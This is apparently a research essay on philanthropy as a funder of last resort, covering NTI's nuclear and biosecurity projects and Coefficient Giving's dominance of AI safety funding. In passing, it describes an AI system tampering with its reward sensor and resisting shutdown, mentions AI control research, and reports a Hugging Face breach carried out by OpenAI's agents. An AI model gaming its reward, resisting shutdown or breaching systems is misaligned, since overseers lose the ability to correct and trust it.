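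The US government may have had the authority to pay. The State Department said at the time that the government lacked this authority, and *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (Kerr, 2002) attributed the same explanation to NTI. But the department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which paid for the American side of the operation, could spend money notwithstanding "any other provision of law". Officials later told Bleek that the fund could have paid for the spent fuel, but that this would have used up its small budget, set an awkward precedent and perhaps annoyed Congress. One of them thought the government could "absolutely" have done the work, but probably not in the time available.

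On that account, NTI's money at Vinca made up for government slowness and reluctance at least as much as for legal limits. Vinca still counts as a case where no state would have paid in time, since officials feared that the political opening in Belgrade might close. But it is a poor example of a government that was legally unable to pay. Holgate was "flabbergasted" that autumn to hear senior officials tell congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they needed. Bleek reports that such assurances hampered efforts, including NTI's, to persuade Congress to change or clarify the law.

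NTI could not do the work alone because it lacked the expertise to clean up a nuclear site and did not want to be liable for accidents there. It offered its $5 million to the State Department, which declined it, and then to the IAEA, which added about $2 million. By 2009 the IAEA and its partners had identified about $41 million for the spent fuel, according to the IAEA's *Serbian Spent Nuclear Fuel to Move to Russia*. The table combines the two sets of contributions that the agency listed.

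| Contributor | Amount ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | 11.1 | 27% |
| Serbia | 11.0 | 27% |
| United States | 7.0 | 17% |
| NTI | 5.0 | 12% |
| Russia | 3.0 | 7% |
| IAEA | 2.9 | 7% |
| Czech Republic | 1.0 | 2% |

NTI thus gave about an eighth of the money, and almost all the rest was public. The European contribution kept the work going in 2008, when the project's manager at the IAEA called it "absolutely crucial" and was still looking for another $25 million (UN News, *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*). By 2009 the United States was also helping to pay for the spent fuel that it had declined to deal with in 2002.

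The last of the spent fuel reached Russia in December 2010, more than eight years after the uranium. AFP's *Serbia's nuclear waste shipped to Russia* (2010) put the overall cost at $55 million, which would reduce NTI's share to 9%. A Serbian minister said that Serbia had paid 60% of this, according to EMG's *Nuclear waste successfully transported from Serbia*. His figure is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's, because even if Serbia had paid the whole difference between $41 million and $55 million, its share would have been about 45%.

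An NTI staff member told Kerr that the organisation was unlikely to take part in further removals, and the IAEA did not ask for its help with the next one, in Uzbekistan. Holgate said there might be 350 research reactors that used or had used such fuel, far too many for any private organisation to deal with.

### Outbreak money and disease networks

NTI has worked since its founding on biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Its role here is harder to judge than at Vinca, because most of the projects have no end date and none has a result as concrete as a truckload of uranium leaving the country.

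One early project was an Emergency Outbreak Response Fund at the World Health Organization (WHO), which NTI lists among its first achievements in the field. Investigators need flights, protective equipment and laboratory tests within days of an outbreak, when a few cases may still be containable, but an appeal to governments can take weeks. A small reserve already in the bank avoids this delay.

Governments later paid for the same idea on a larger scale. In 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how slowly money arrived, the WHO set up its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, with governments as the main contributors. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people and embarrassed the WHO, which is enough to explain the new fund. NTI may also have helped to show that advance money was useful, but giving it any credit for the fund is an inference.

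NTI also helped create regional disease surveillance networks, through which neighbouring countries share information about outbreaks. The one in the Middle East brings together Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials. The obstacle there was more political than financial. Infections cross borders even when governments do not talk to each other, and a private American organisation could invite all sides to a meeting without any of them having to invite the others. NTI then linked the Middle Eastern group with those in Southern Africa and Southeast Asia in what it calls a "network of networks".

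A handover would look different here because the networks depend on health ministries from the start. A donor can pay for meetings, training and a small secretariat, but only public laboratories and clinics can report cases. The networks' existence doesn't show whether they have caught outbreaks that the ministries would have missed without the gift.

The clearest case of a government picking up NTI's biosecurity work is the US response to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by the US National Academies that NTI helped to pay for. The report dealt with research that could help both medicine and weapons-makers. According to NTI, it led the US government to change its oversight of federally funded research of this kind and to create an advisory board on biosecurity. The board closely matched one that the report had recommended, though the anthrax letters of 2001 had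 already made officials receptive.

### A report card for 195 countries

NTI's best-known biosecurity project is the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well 195 countries can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. NTI produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The first edition came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, and the second in 2021.

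Governments were awkwardly placed to fill this gap themselves. The WHO already organised expert reviews of national preparedness, but these are voluntary, and the country under review takes part in them. Health ministries are reluctant to rate each other publicly, and the WHO has good reason to avoid harsh criticism of the member states it depends on. A private body can rate every country without asking permission. For the same reason, no government has taken over the Index, and it would be much less useful if one did.

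Most of the money came from one donor, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. With the Robertson Foundation, it supported a pilot in which experts from 12 countries helped design the scoring. It then gave $3.56 million for the full Index, according to NTI's announcement, and the Gates Foundation gave $250,000.

The first edition asked 140 questions about each country, grouped under six headings:

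- preventing the emergence or release of pathogens
- detecting and reporting epidemics
- responding quickly
- treating the sick and protecting health workers
- complying with international norms
- the risk environment, which includes political stability, infrastructure and public trust

Researchers answered the questions from published sources only, so countries got no credit for plans they kept secret. They used the answers to score each country from 0 to 100 under each heading, and a panel of experts decided how much each heading counted towards the total. The average total was 40.2. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

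NTI hoped the Index's scores would make governments accountable for their spending on health security, reward those that had improved, and help development banks and donors decide what to fund. Jaime Yassif, then head of NTI's biosecurity programme, made a similar case in 2024, calling the Index the only comprehensive, independent tool of its kind that can be repeated every few years (NTI (2024)). That may be true, but it doesn't show that the Index is accurate, and by 2024 the Index had been severely tested.

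### How the scores fared in the pandemic

The United States and Britain, the top two countries in the first Index, had some of the highest reported death tolls from COVID-19 in the pandemic's first year. Several research groups checked whether this was a general pattern.

In a 2020 *PLOS ONE* paper, Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared the scores of OECD members, mostly rich countries, with how they had fared in the first months of the pandemic. They found that the Index had overestimated the preparedness of some high scorers and underestimated that of some lower scorers. Najmul Haider and colleagues found that scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the virus or with their death rates. Tess Aitken and colleagues described the Index in their paper's title as "predictive of COVID-19 burden, but in the opposite direction", because countries with higher scores reported more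 cases and deaths.

These studies share two weaknesses. A country with good laboratories and death registers finds more of its cases and deaths, so a well-prepared country can look worse merely because it counts better. The countries with the highest scores also tend to have old populations, and COVID-19 killed old people at far higher rates than young ones. If Italy and Uganda had been equally good at protecting people of every age, Italy would still have had many more deaths per head.

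In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in *BMJ Global Health*. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, they used excess deaths, the number above what would have been normal without the pandemic, which also includes victims who were never tested. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country. A ratio above one means a country did worse than expected for its age structure. They then tested whether countries with higher Index scores had lower ratios, after adjusting for national income.

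The estimated coefficient for the overall score was −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). The association was strongest for the risk environment, at −0.30, and weaker for detection, at −0.09.

This is better evidence than the early studies, but it doesn't settle the matter. Ledesma's team took its excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. When it repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, the result did not hold. Many poor countries register few of their deaths, so all estimates of their excess deaths depend on statistical models. If a model predicts deaths partly from features that also raise a country's Index score, such as the quality of its health care, the model itself creates some of the correlation. Ledesma's team also included people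 who work on the Index, among them Jennifer Nuzzo, one of its original leaders. They had an obvious stake in the result, although they published the checks that failed.

The pattern across the six categories may matter more than the overall score. A grant for laboratories cannot create trust or political stability. If those did the most to keep people alive, the Index measured something real but was a weaker guide to where additional health-security money should go than NTI had hoped.

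Nuzzo and two colleagues from NTI had published their main reply in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2020. They argued that the Index measures what a country has but cannot predict whether leaders will use it. They pointed out that the United States came first overall but scored badly on public confidence in government and access to health care. The Index's second edition, revised in light of COVID-19, concluded that every country remained dangerously unprepared.

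The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a country can fail to use the capacity it has. But the distinction between capacity and performance can excuse almost any bad result, and an index that no pandemic could provide evidence against would be of little use to a finance minister. It would be safer to rely on a low score as a warning than on a high score as a reassurance. A country that cannot test for a new virus will not detect it early, whatever its politics, but a country with excellent laboratories may still detect it late.

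NTI has continued the approach with an Africa Health Security Index. In October 2026, it brought together African ambassadors, American officials and philanthropists to discuss what the data meant for preparedness as aid budgets changed.

### Checking orders for DNA

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome through the post. Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from specialist companies, and the episode showed that a company might not notice what it was making. Gerhard notes in *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* that a short piece of a genome is far from a working virus, but the industry took the warning seriously. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders.

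Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, they look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing one. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a July 2026 opinion piece, DNA company executive Jason Gammack wrote that, as a result, a company that skips the checks may win business from one that does them, and that a single careless company can undermine everyone else's work.

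NTI launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) as a separate organisation in 2024. The Geneva-based organisation offers free, open-source screening software, so small companies do not have to develop their own. It also works on international standards. A government could have paid for such software, but a tool from one country's security services might have attracted few users in other countries. Companies that had already invested in their own screening had little reason to give it to competitors.

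IBBIS grew out of an NTI programme that Open Philanthropy had funded heavily, including two grants in 2020 totalling $8.5 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*. Philanthropy therefore paid for much of the work that led to IBBIS, though it is unclear who would have paid otherwise. The industry already had its consortium and might eventually have produced a shared tool, but it had not done so in the 15 years before IBBIS opened.

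IBBIS can make screening DNA orders cheap, but only a government can make it compulsory, and the companies that most need to be made to screen are the least likely to volunteer. A donor therefore cannot take the government's place here, as one did at Vinca when the State Department said it lacked legal authority.

The US government has begun to do so, unevenly. It first acted through research funding. From 26 April 2025, companies that sell synthetic DNA to federally funded researchers had to meet a set of requirements, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. This covers many customers because the government funds so much research, but it does not cover buyers who use private money.

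From 13 October 2026 the federal standard also required companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. The change matters because AI tools can now design sequences that keep a harmful function while no longer resembling known threats. But judging function is much harder than looking for a match. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do it.

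In August 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the White House's biodefence team had dwindled and that new safeguards were late, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. By November the administration had imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA, and *Science* described the response from biosecurity experts as "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire.

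The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would go further by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA companies screen both their orders and their customers. It would also set up a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test screening tools and require a review of which federal agencies are responsible for what, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI has endorsed the bill. California's legislature has considered a similar measure, Assembly Bill 1864, though Gammack warned that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

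If Congress passes the bill, the American part of the gap will largely close, and IBBIS's software may become more useful because companies will need some way to comply. The gap would remain elsewhere. DNA can be shipped by post, so a buyer whom an American company refuses can try a company in a country with no such law.

NTI has taken a similar approach with organisations that fund research. In 2024 it launched the Bio Funders Compact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that finances vaccines. Signatories agree to guard against misuse of the research they fund, for example by reviewing risks before awarding a grant and writing safety conditions into the contract. Two funds, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund, joined at the start. Like DNA screening, the compact is voluntary, but scientists who need a grant from a signatory have a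 strong reason to accept its terms.

### The donor behind the donor

NTI began as a donor but increasingly received grants itself. The money it spent at Vinca came largely from its co-founder. Open Philanthropy later funded the expansion of its biosecurity programme with a grant of $6 million over three years, which NTI's headline said would "transform" its biosecurity mission. In the same announcement, NTI thanked the Gates Foundation for $250,000.

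With the $3.56 million for the Index and the $8.5 million in 2020, the grants come to at least $18 million in a few years. NTI, itself a funder of last resort, therefore had its own funder of last resort in Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in biosecurity in 2019, NTI could have kept its nuclear work but would have had to find most of the money for the Index elsewhere. The Gates Foundation was the obvious candidate, since it had far more money and was already contributing, but the size of its grant suggests it did not see the Index as a priority.

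This dependence does not necessarily mean that Open Philanthropy controlled NTI's work. NTI had worked on outbreaks for more than 15 years before Open Philanthropy's large grants, and it had started rating countries' nuclear security before it rated their health security. The $6 million was for operations as well as programmes, which gives a grantee more freedom than a contract for one report. It is just as plausible that Open Philanthropy chose NTI because the two already agreed. Yassif had run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantmaking before she joined NTI. Such a move is not unusual in a field with few experts and few employers, but it makes it harder to say whose ideas the programme reflects.

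A large donor's choices also influence other donors. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, used to recommend NTI's biosecurity programme based on an evaluation by another adviser, Founders Pledge. It also cited grants from Open Philanthropy, the main donor, as a sign that the programme was cost-effective. Treating those grants as evidence makes sense if Open Philanthropy researched the programme carefully. But donors who follow one another are not judging independently, and if Open Philanthropy stopped funding the programme, the others might stop too.

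Giving What We Can later dropped the recommendation when it decided to rely on fewer evaluators. It had not found fault with NTI's work, and it still accepts donations for the programme. A change in an adviser's method can therefore affect a charity's income even if the charity itself has not changed.

### NTI at twenty-five

Most of the people who built NTI have now left their leadership roles. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, succeeded Nunn as chief executive in 2017. Christine Wormuth, Secretary of the Army under President Biden, replaced Moniz on 17 November 2025 (NTI, 2025). Joan Rohlfing, NTI's long-serving president, had stepped down that June. Nunn has since handed the chair to Ray Rothrock, a technology investor, and Jake Jordan now leads the biosecurity programme.

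NTI remains close to government. Its board has gained a former head of NASA, a former head of the US Navy and, as an honorary member, Senator Todd Young, who chairs a commission on biotechnology and national security that Congress created (NTI). Such connections help a small organisation get its proposals heard. They helped at Vinca, where Nunn twice telephoned Armitage to keep the project going after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also make NTI's influence hard to measure, because private calls are less well documented than grants.

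NTI is losing its original donors. The UN Foundation (2026) announced that Turner had died on 6 May 2026. On 1 December NTI mourned Warren Buffett, a supporter for 25 years whose $50 million had helped to create an international bank of nuclear fuel. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear security, had already left the field. Open Philanthropy's money was for biosecurity, so it did not replace their nuclear funding.

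## How did one donor come to dominate the funding of AI safety?

Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of NTI's biosecurity work, plays a far larger part in AI safety. It began making grants in the field in 2015, when few donors took the subject seriously. Much of its lead is recent, as its yearly commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. It now expects to commit more than $1 billion a year to a field that spent less than $2 million in 2014.

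### Before the large grants

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at two small organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015, mainly because MIRI grew and companies began to do some research. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and together they spent perhaps $6.6 million.

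Elon Musk made the largest early gift. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, for a three-year programme of research grants. Open Philanthropy contributed a smaller amount. Musk then turned his attention and money to OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time.

By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI safety, according to Lifeboat's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of this, $5.5 million went to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That grant was nearly as large as the whole field's spending in 2016, though the centre would not have spent it all in one year.

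In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation "jumpstarted the field" from 2015. That overstates its role in 2015, when the field was already doubling in size with little of the organisation's money, but the claim is easier to defend for later years.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more work would help). Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization at the time, applied these criteria to AI in May 2016.

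Karnofsky argued for the importance of AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected most of the effects to be good, and he thought a globally catastrophic accident fairly unlikely because people would take precautions. But the possible harm was so great that he considered even a small chance of it worth a lot of effort.

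Karnofsky thought the cause was neglected because most AI researchers were not working on these risks, and the few organisations working on them had little contact with mainstream AI research. Government funders were interested but seemed to operate "under heavy constraints". He knew of no other private funder on a similar scale, since Musk was occupied with OpenAI.

His main reservation had long been tractability. If transformative AI was many decades away, its builders might use methods so different from those of 2016 that earlier safety research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he came to think the technology might arrive sooner, in which case the methods of 2016 might still matter. Researchers he spoke to also persuaded him that there were specific technical problems to work on. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might discover that it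 can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor.

The argument is least secure on tractability. A cause can be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it, and Karnofsky's evidence that AI risk was different was mostly expert opinion. Berger, who then worked on global health and American policy, writes that he initially doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. Karnofsky saw "much room for debate" and warned that donors could do harm, for instance by encouraging alarmist publicity that led to bad regulation. He backed the work anyway because he thought philanthropy was good at supporting a small field for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

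### From $46 million to $1 billion

Coefficient's yearly totals are easy to confuse because it groups its AI grants in several ways. Its public database shows about $46 million of AI safety grants in 2023. Coefficient also reports spending $46 million in 2024 on technical safety research alone. With security and field-building (training people and helping new organisations to start) included, the 2024 total is $168 million.

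| Coefficient's AI giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research only | $46m | $157m | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | over $1,000m |

Coefficient Giving could have expanded its funding sooner. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It issued a detailed call for proposals in early 2025 and made more than 200 technical grants that year.

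The jump in 2026 seems to have surprised even Coefficient's chief executive, Berger. In March he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he would rather build organisations that could use more money later. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Muehlhauser, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). In August alone Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

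In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, explains why its funding has increased. She now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. She also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well when it comes. Coefficient has therefore made larger grants and simplified approval, so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

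A commitment made in 2026 may pay for work in later years. Coefficient's latest grant to the research group Epoch AI, for example, is $68 million over three years. The $1 billion is therefore more than AI safety organisations will spend in 2026.

### The other funders

Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, publishes the fullest current list of donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it updated on 1 November. The shares in the table are calculated from the bulletin's figures, and a dash marks a missing figure.

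| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected 2026 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
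| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish foundation with many donors | – | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money until 2026 | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant round with several donors | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science funder | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
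| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers's fund | – | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | | **566** | | **1,852** | |

Many of these figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI grants, but had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it later took down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's total at about $350 million by doubling the apparent total for the first half of the year.

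Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the Long-Term Future Fund put some of its last money into Lightcone Commons. Other money is missing. The $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 includes only grants in its public database, where grants often appear late or not at all. The database does not contain its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. There is also no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

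### How concentrated is the money?

Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but it is still four times as large as the next-largest funder's. The 2025 figure does not change much under different assumptions. If Astralis had given away all $30 million of its early money that year, Coefficient's share would have been 69%. About $85 million of Coefficient's total came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, some of which may have had little to do with AI. Without that fund, Coefficient's share would have been 67%.

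The fall in 2026 is less certain because it depends on money that other funders had not fully paid out by November. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

A share for one funder says nothing about how the rest of the money is divided. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes account of every funder. It is the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares. A field with a single funder scores 100², or 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000. For 2025 the calculation is:

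- Coefficient: 72.2² ≈ 5,213
- Longview: 10.6² ≈ 112
- SFF: 6.2² ≈ 38
- Macroscopic: 5.3² ≈ 28
- all others: about 11

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI safety funding, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share, fell from about 5,400 to about 3,300 in 2026. Coefficient contributes about 2,916 to the 2026 figure, the OpenAI Foundation 182, Longview 117, Macroscopic and Astralis 29 each, and the others about 25 combined. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score, which rose from fewer than two to about three. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index exceeds 1,800.

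These calculations treat organisations as independent, but some share a donor. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and had tentatively promised about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. If this is on top of the $1 billion from Coefficient, about 56% of the money expected for 2026 comes through Coefficient or directly from him. SFF was the main alternative to Coefficient for years, but nearly half of its latest main round came from Moskovitz.

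### Why other estimates are lower

Published estimates of Coefficient's share of AI safety funding range from about 30% to 60%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts it at 30–40% of all tracked funding, based on about $336 million of grants since 2017. That implies a total of roughly $840 million to $1.1 billion from all funders. The article later mislabels the $336 million as Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011. Smith reports that Coefficient has given away about $7 billion. *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page, gives a share of about 55%, based on annual giving of $65 million, which implies total funding of only about $118 million a year.

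Much of the disagreement is over what to include in the total. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, SFF about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million, which made Open Philanthropy's share of the three 57%. But companies also paid for safety research by their own staff. Based on team sizes and salaries, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent roughly $32 million, with a plausible range of $19–54 million. Including this spending reduces Open Philanthropy's share to 41%.

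An independent research group that wants to know where else it could get a grant should use the share that excludes company spending, since it cannot apply for part of Anthropic's payroll. The share that includes companies is more useful for estimating how much safety research would exist without Coefficient. Companies' safety budgets are probably much larger now than in 2023, so Coefficient's share of all safety spending may be well below 54%.

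In one article, Coefficient Giving called its own share of AI safety philanthropy "concentrated". The article also estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to climate causes in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies about $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be only 22–37%, much less than its 2025 share on Manifund's figures. Coefficient's estimate must include donors that Manifund leaves out, or define AI safety more broadly.

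If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, it is now only five to eight times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects to go to AI safety in 2026. AI safety is therefore still a small cause by the standards of large-scale philanthropy. How much either cause should receive is a separate question, which depends on the size of the risks and what more money could achieve.

### Why nobody has caught up

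In 2024 Coefficient committed about four times as much to AI safety as SFF gave in total. The ratio rose to ten to one in 2025 and is likely to be about 16 to one in 2026, mainly because Coefficient has committed more. SFF gave $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and expects to distribute $64 million from its main round in 2026. It gives less than Coefficient because Tallinn, its main donor, has a much smaller fortune than Moskovitz.

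Other donors stopped funding AI safety or never started. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100–200 small grants a year, made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had followed through. The bulletin's compiler noted in the summer edition that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Growing public concern about AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. GTR's fund, which Beckers launched in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, is only a partial exception, because his foundation had made AI safety grants since 2023.

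Staff are another constraint, because someone has to find good projects, check them and sometimes persuade a founder to start one. Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, out of about 140 at all the funders in Manifund's table. That is 54%, the same as its share of the expected money, though the match is partly luck because the count leaves out the part-time evaluators who choose grants for SFF and Lightcone Commons. Still, a new donor with a billion dollars could not quickly copy Coefficient's work without hiring many of the same people.

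Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually stays in an account for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF gives away millions of dollars after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators.

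Muehlhauser replied that some organisations don't want more of Coefficient's money because they are trying to find other donors. He said that others could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that some were waiting for staff to review them. He added that his team spends much of its time planning and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than judging applications. This is reasonable, but it means the shortage of grantmakers results partly from the kind of grantmaking Coefficient has chosen to do.

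### What the grants paid for

Coefficient Giving lists many of the organisations and projects it has supported. It chose these examples as successes, so they are better evidence of what its grants paid for than of how well the grants worked on average.

Much of the money has gone to research groups. Redwood Research works on AI control, methods meant to keep AI systems safe even if they try to get around their safeguards. Resolution, led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, plans to expand mathematically rigorous research on making AI systems do what people intend. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026).

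A second group of grants has paid for **testing and public data**. Coefficient supported Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford that evaluators use to test AI models before release, and LAB-Bench, a similar test for biology. It has also funded Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends. Companies have little commercial reason to produce such data for the public.

**Training programmes** have received money since the field was very small. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, which later became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year, and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them might have entered the field without MATS, which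 accepts only 4–7% of applicants, many of whom must already have wanted such a career. To estimate the programme's effect, someone would have to compare the people it accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

Coefficient has also funded policy institutes, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND and the Center for New American Security. Some of their work is on preventing the theft of advanced AI models and building security controls into computer chips.

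Coefficient presents its early funding of Redwood as a success. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents had carried out. Coefficient's grantmakers have recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. That averages more than $35 million a year, about 12 times the $2.9 million Redwood spent in 2024, according to the tax filing cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood received almost no contributions that year, so its income was only $22,060 and it lived off its reserves.

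### When was Coefficient the last resort?

Some of the best evidence that nobody else would have paid comes from the early years, 2016 to 2018. Musk had moved on by then, SFF did not yet exist, and the Long-Term Future Fund was new and small. Companies were spending perhaps $1.6 million a year on their own safety research in 2016, and Karnofsky had found government funders constrained. A new university centre that needed several million dollars had few other funders to ask. But Russell was already one of the best-known people in AI, so he might have raised money for a smaller centre elsewhere, or for the same one a few years later.

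The case is weaker for small grants from 2019 onward. Several other donors could have found $250,000 for MATS, though there is no record of whether they would have. Other donors sometimes did fund work first. Timaeus, a research group, started in 2023 with $143,000 from four people giving through Manifund, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. It later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million. Coefficient has also said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for technical research before Coefficient increased its own grants.

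Coefficient's claim is even stronger for the very large grants it has made since 2025. SFF recommended $63 million for 115 grants in its main 2026 round, less than half of the $160 million that Coefficient gave to Resolution alone. Longview and Macroscopic could perhaps have supported Resolution on a smaller scale, but neither could have matched Coefficient's grant without using most or all of its expected budget for the year. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money, but a group that wants to scrutinise OpenAI has good reason to seek funding elsewhere.

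Whether safety research needed a donor depends as much on the kind of work as on when it was done. Companies need AI models that follow instructions, so they would have paid for a good deal of technical safety research without any donor. They have less reason to pay for outsiders who publish unwelcome findings, or for policy research that might lead to stricter rules. They also have less reason to train researchers, who may leave for a rival. Companies do pay for some outside work. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, but the fund appears to be winding down.

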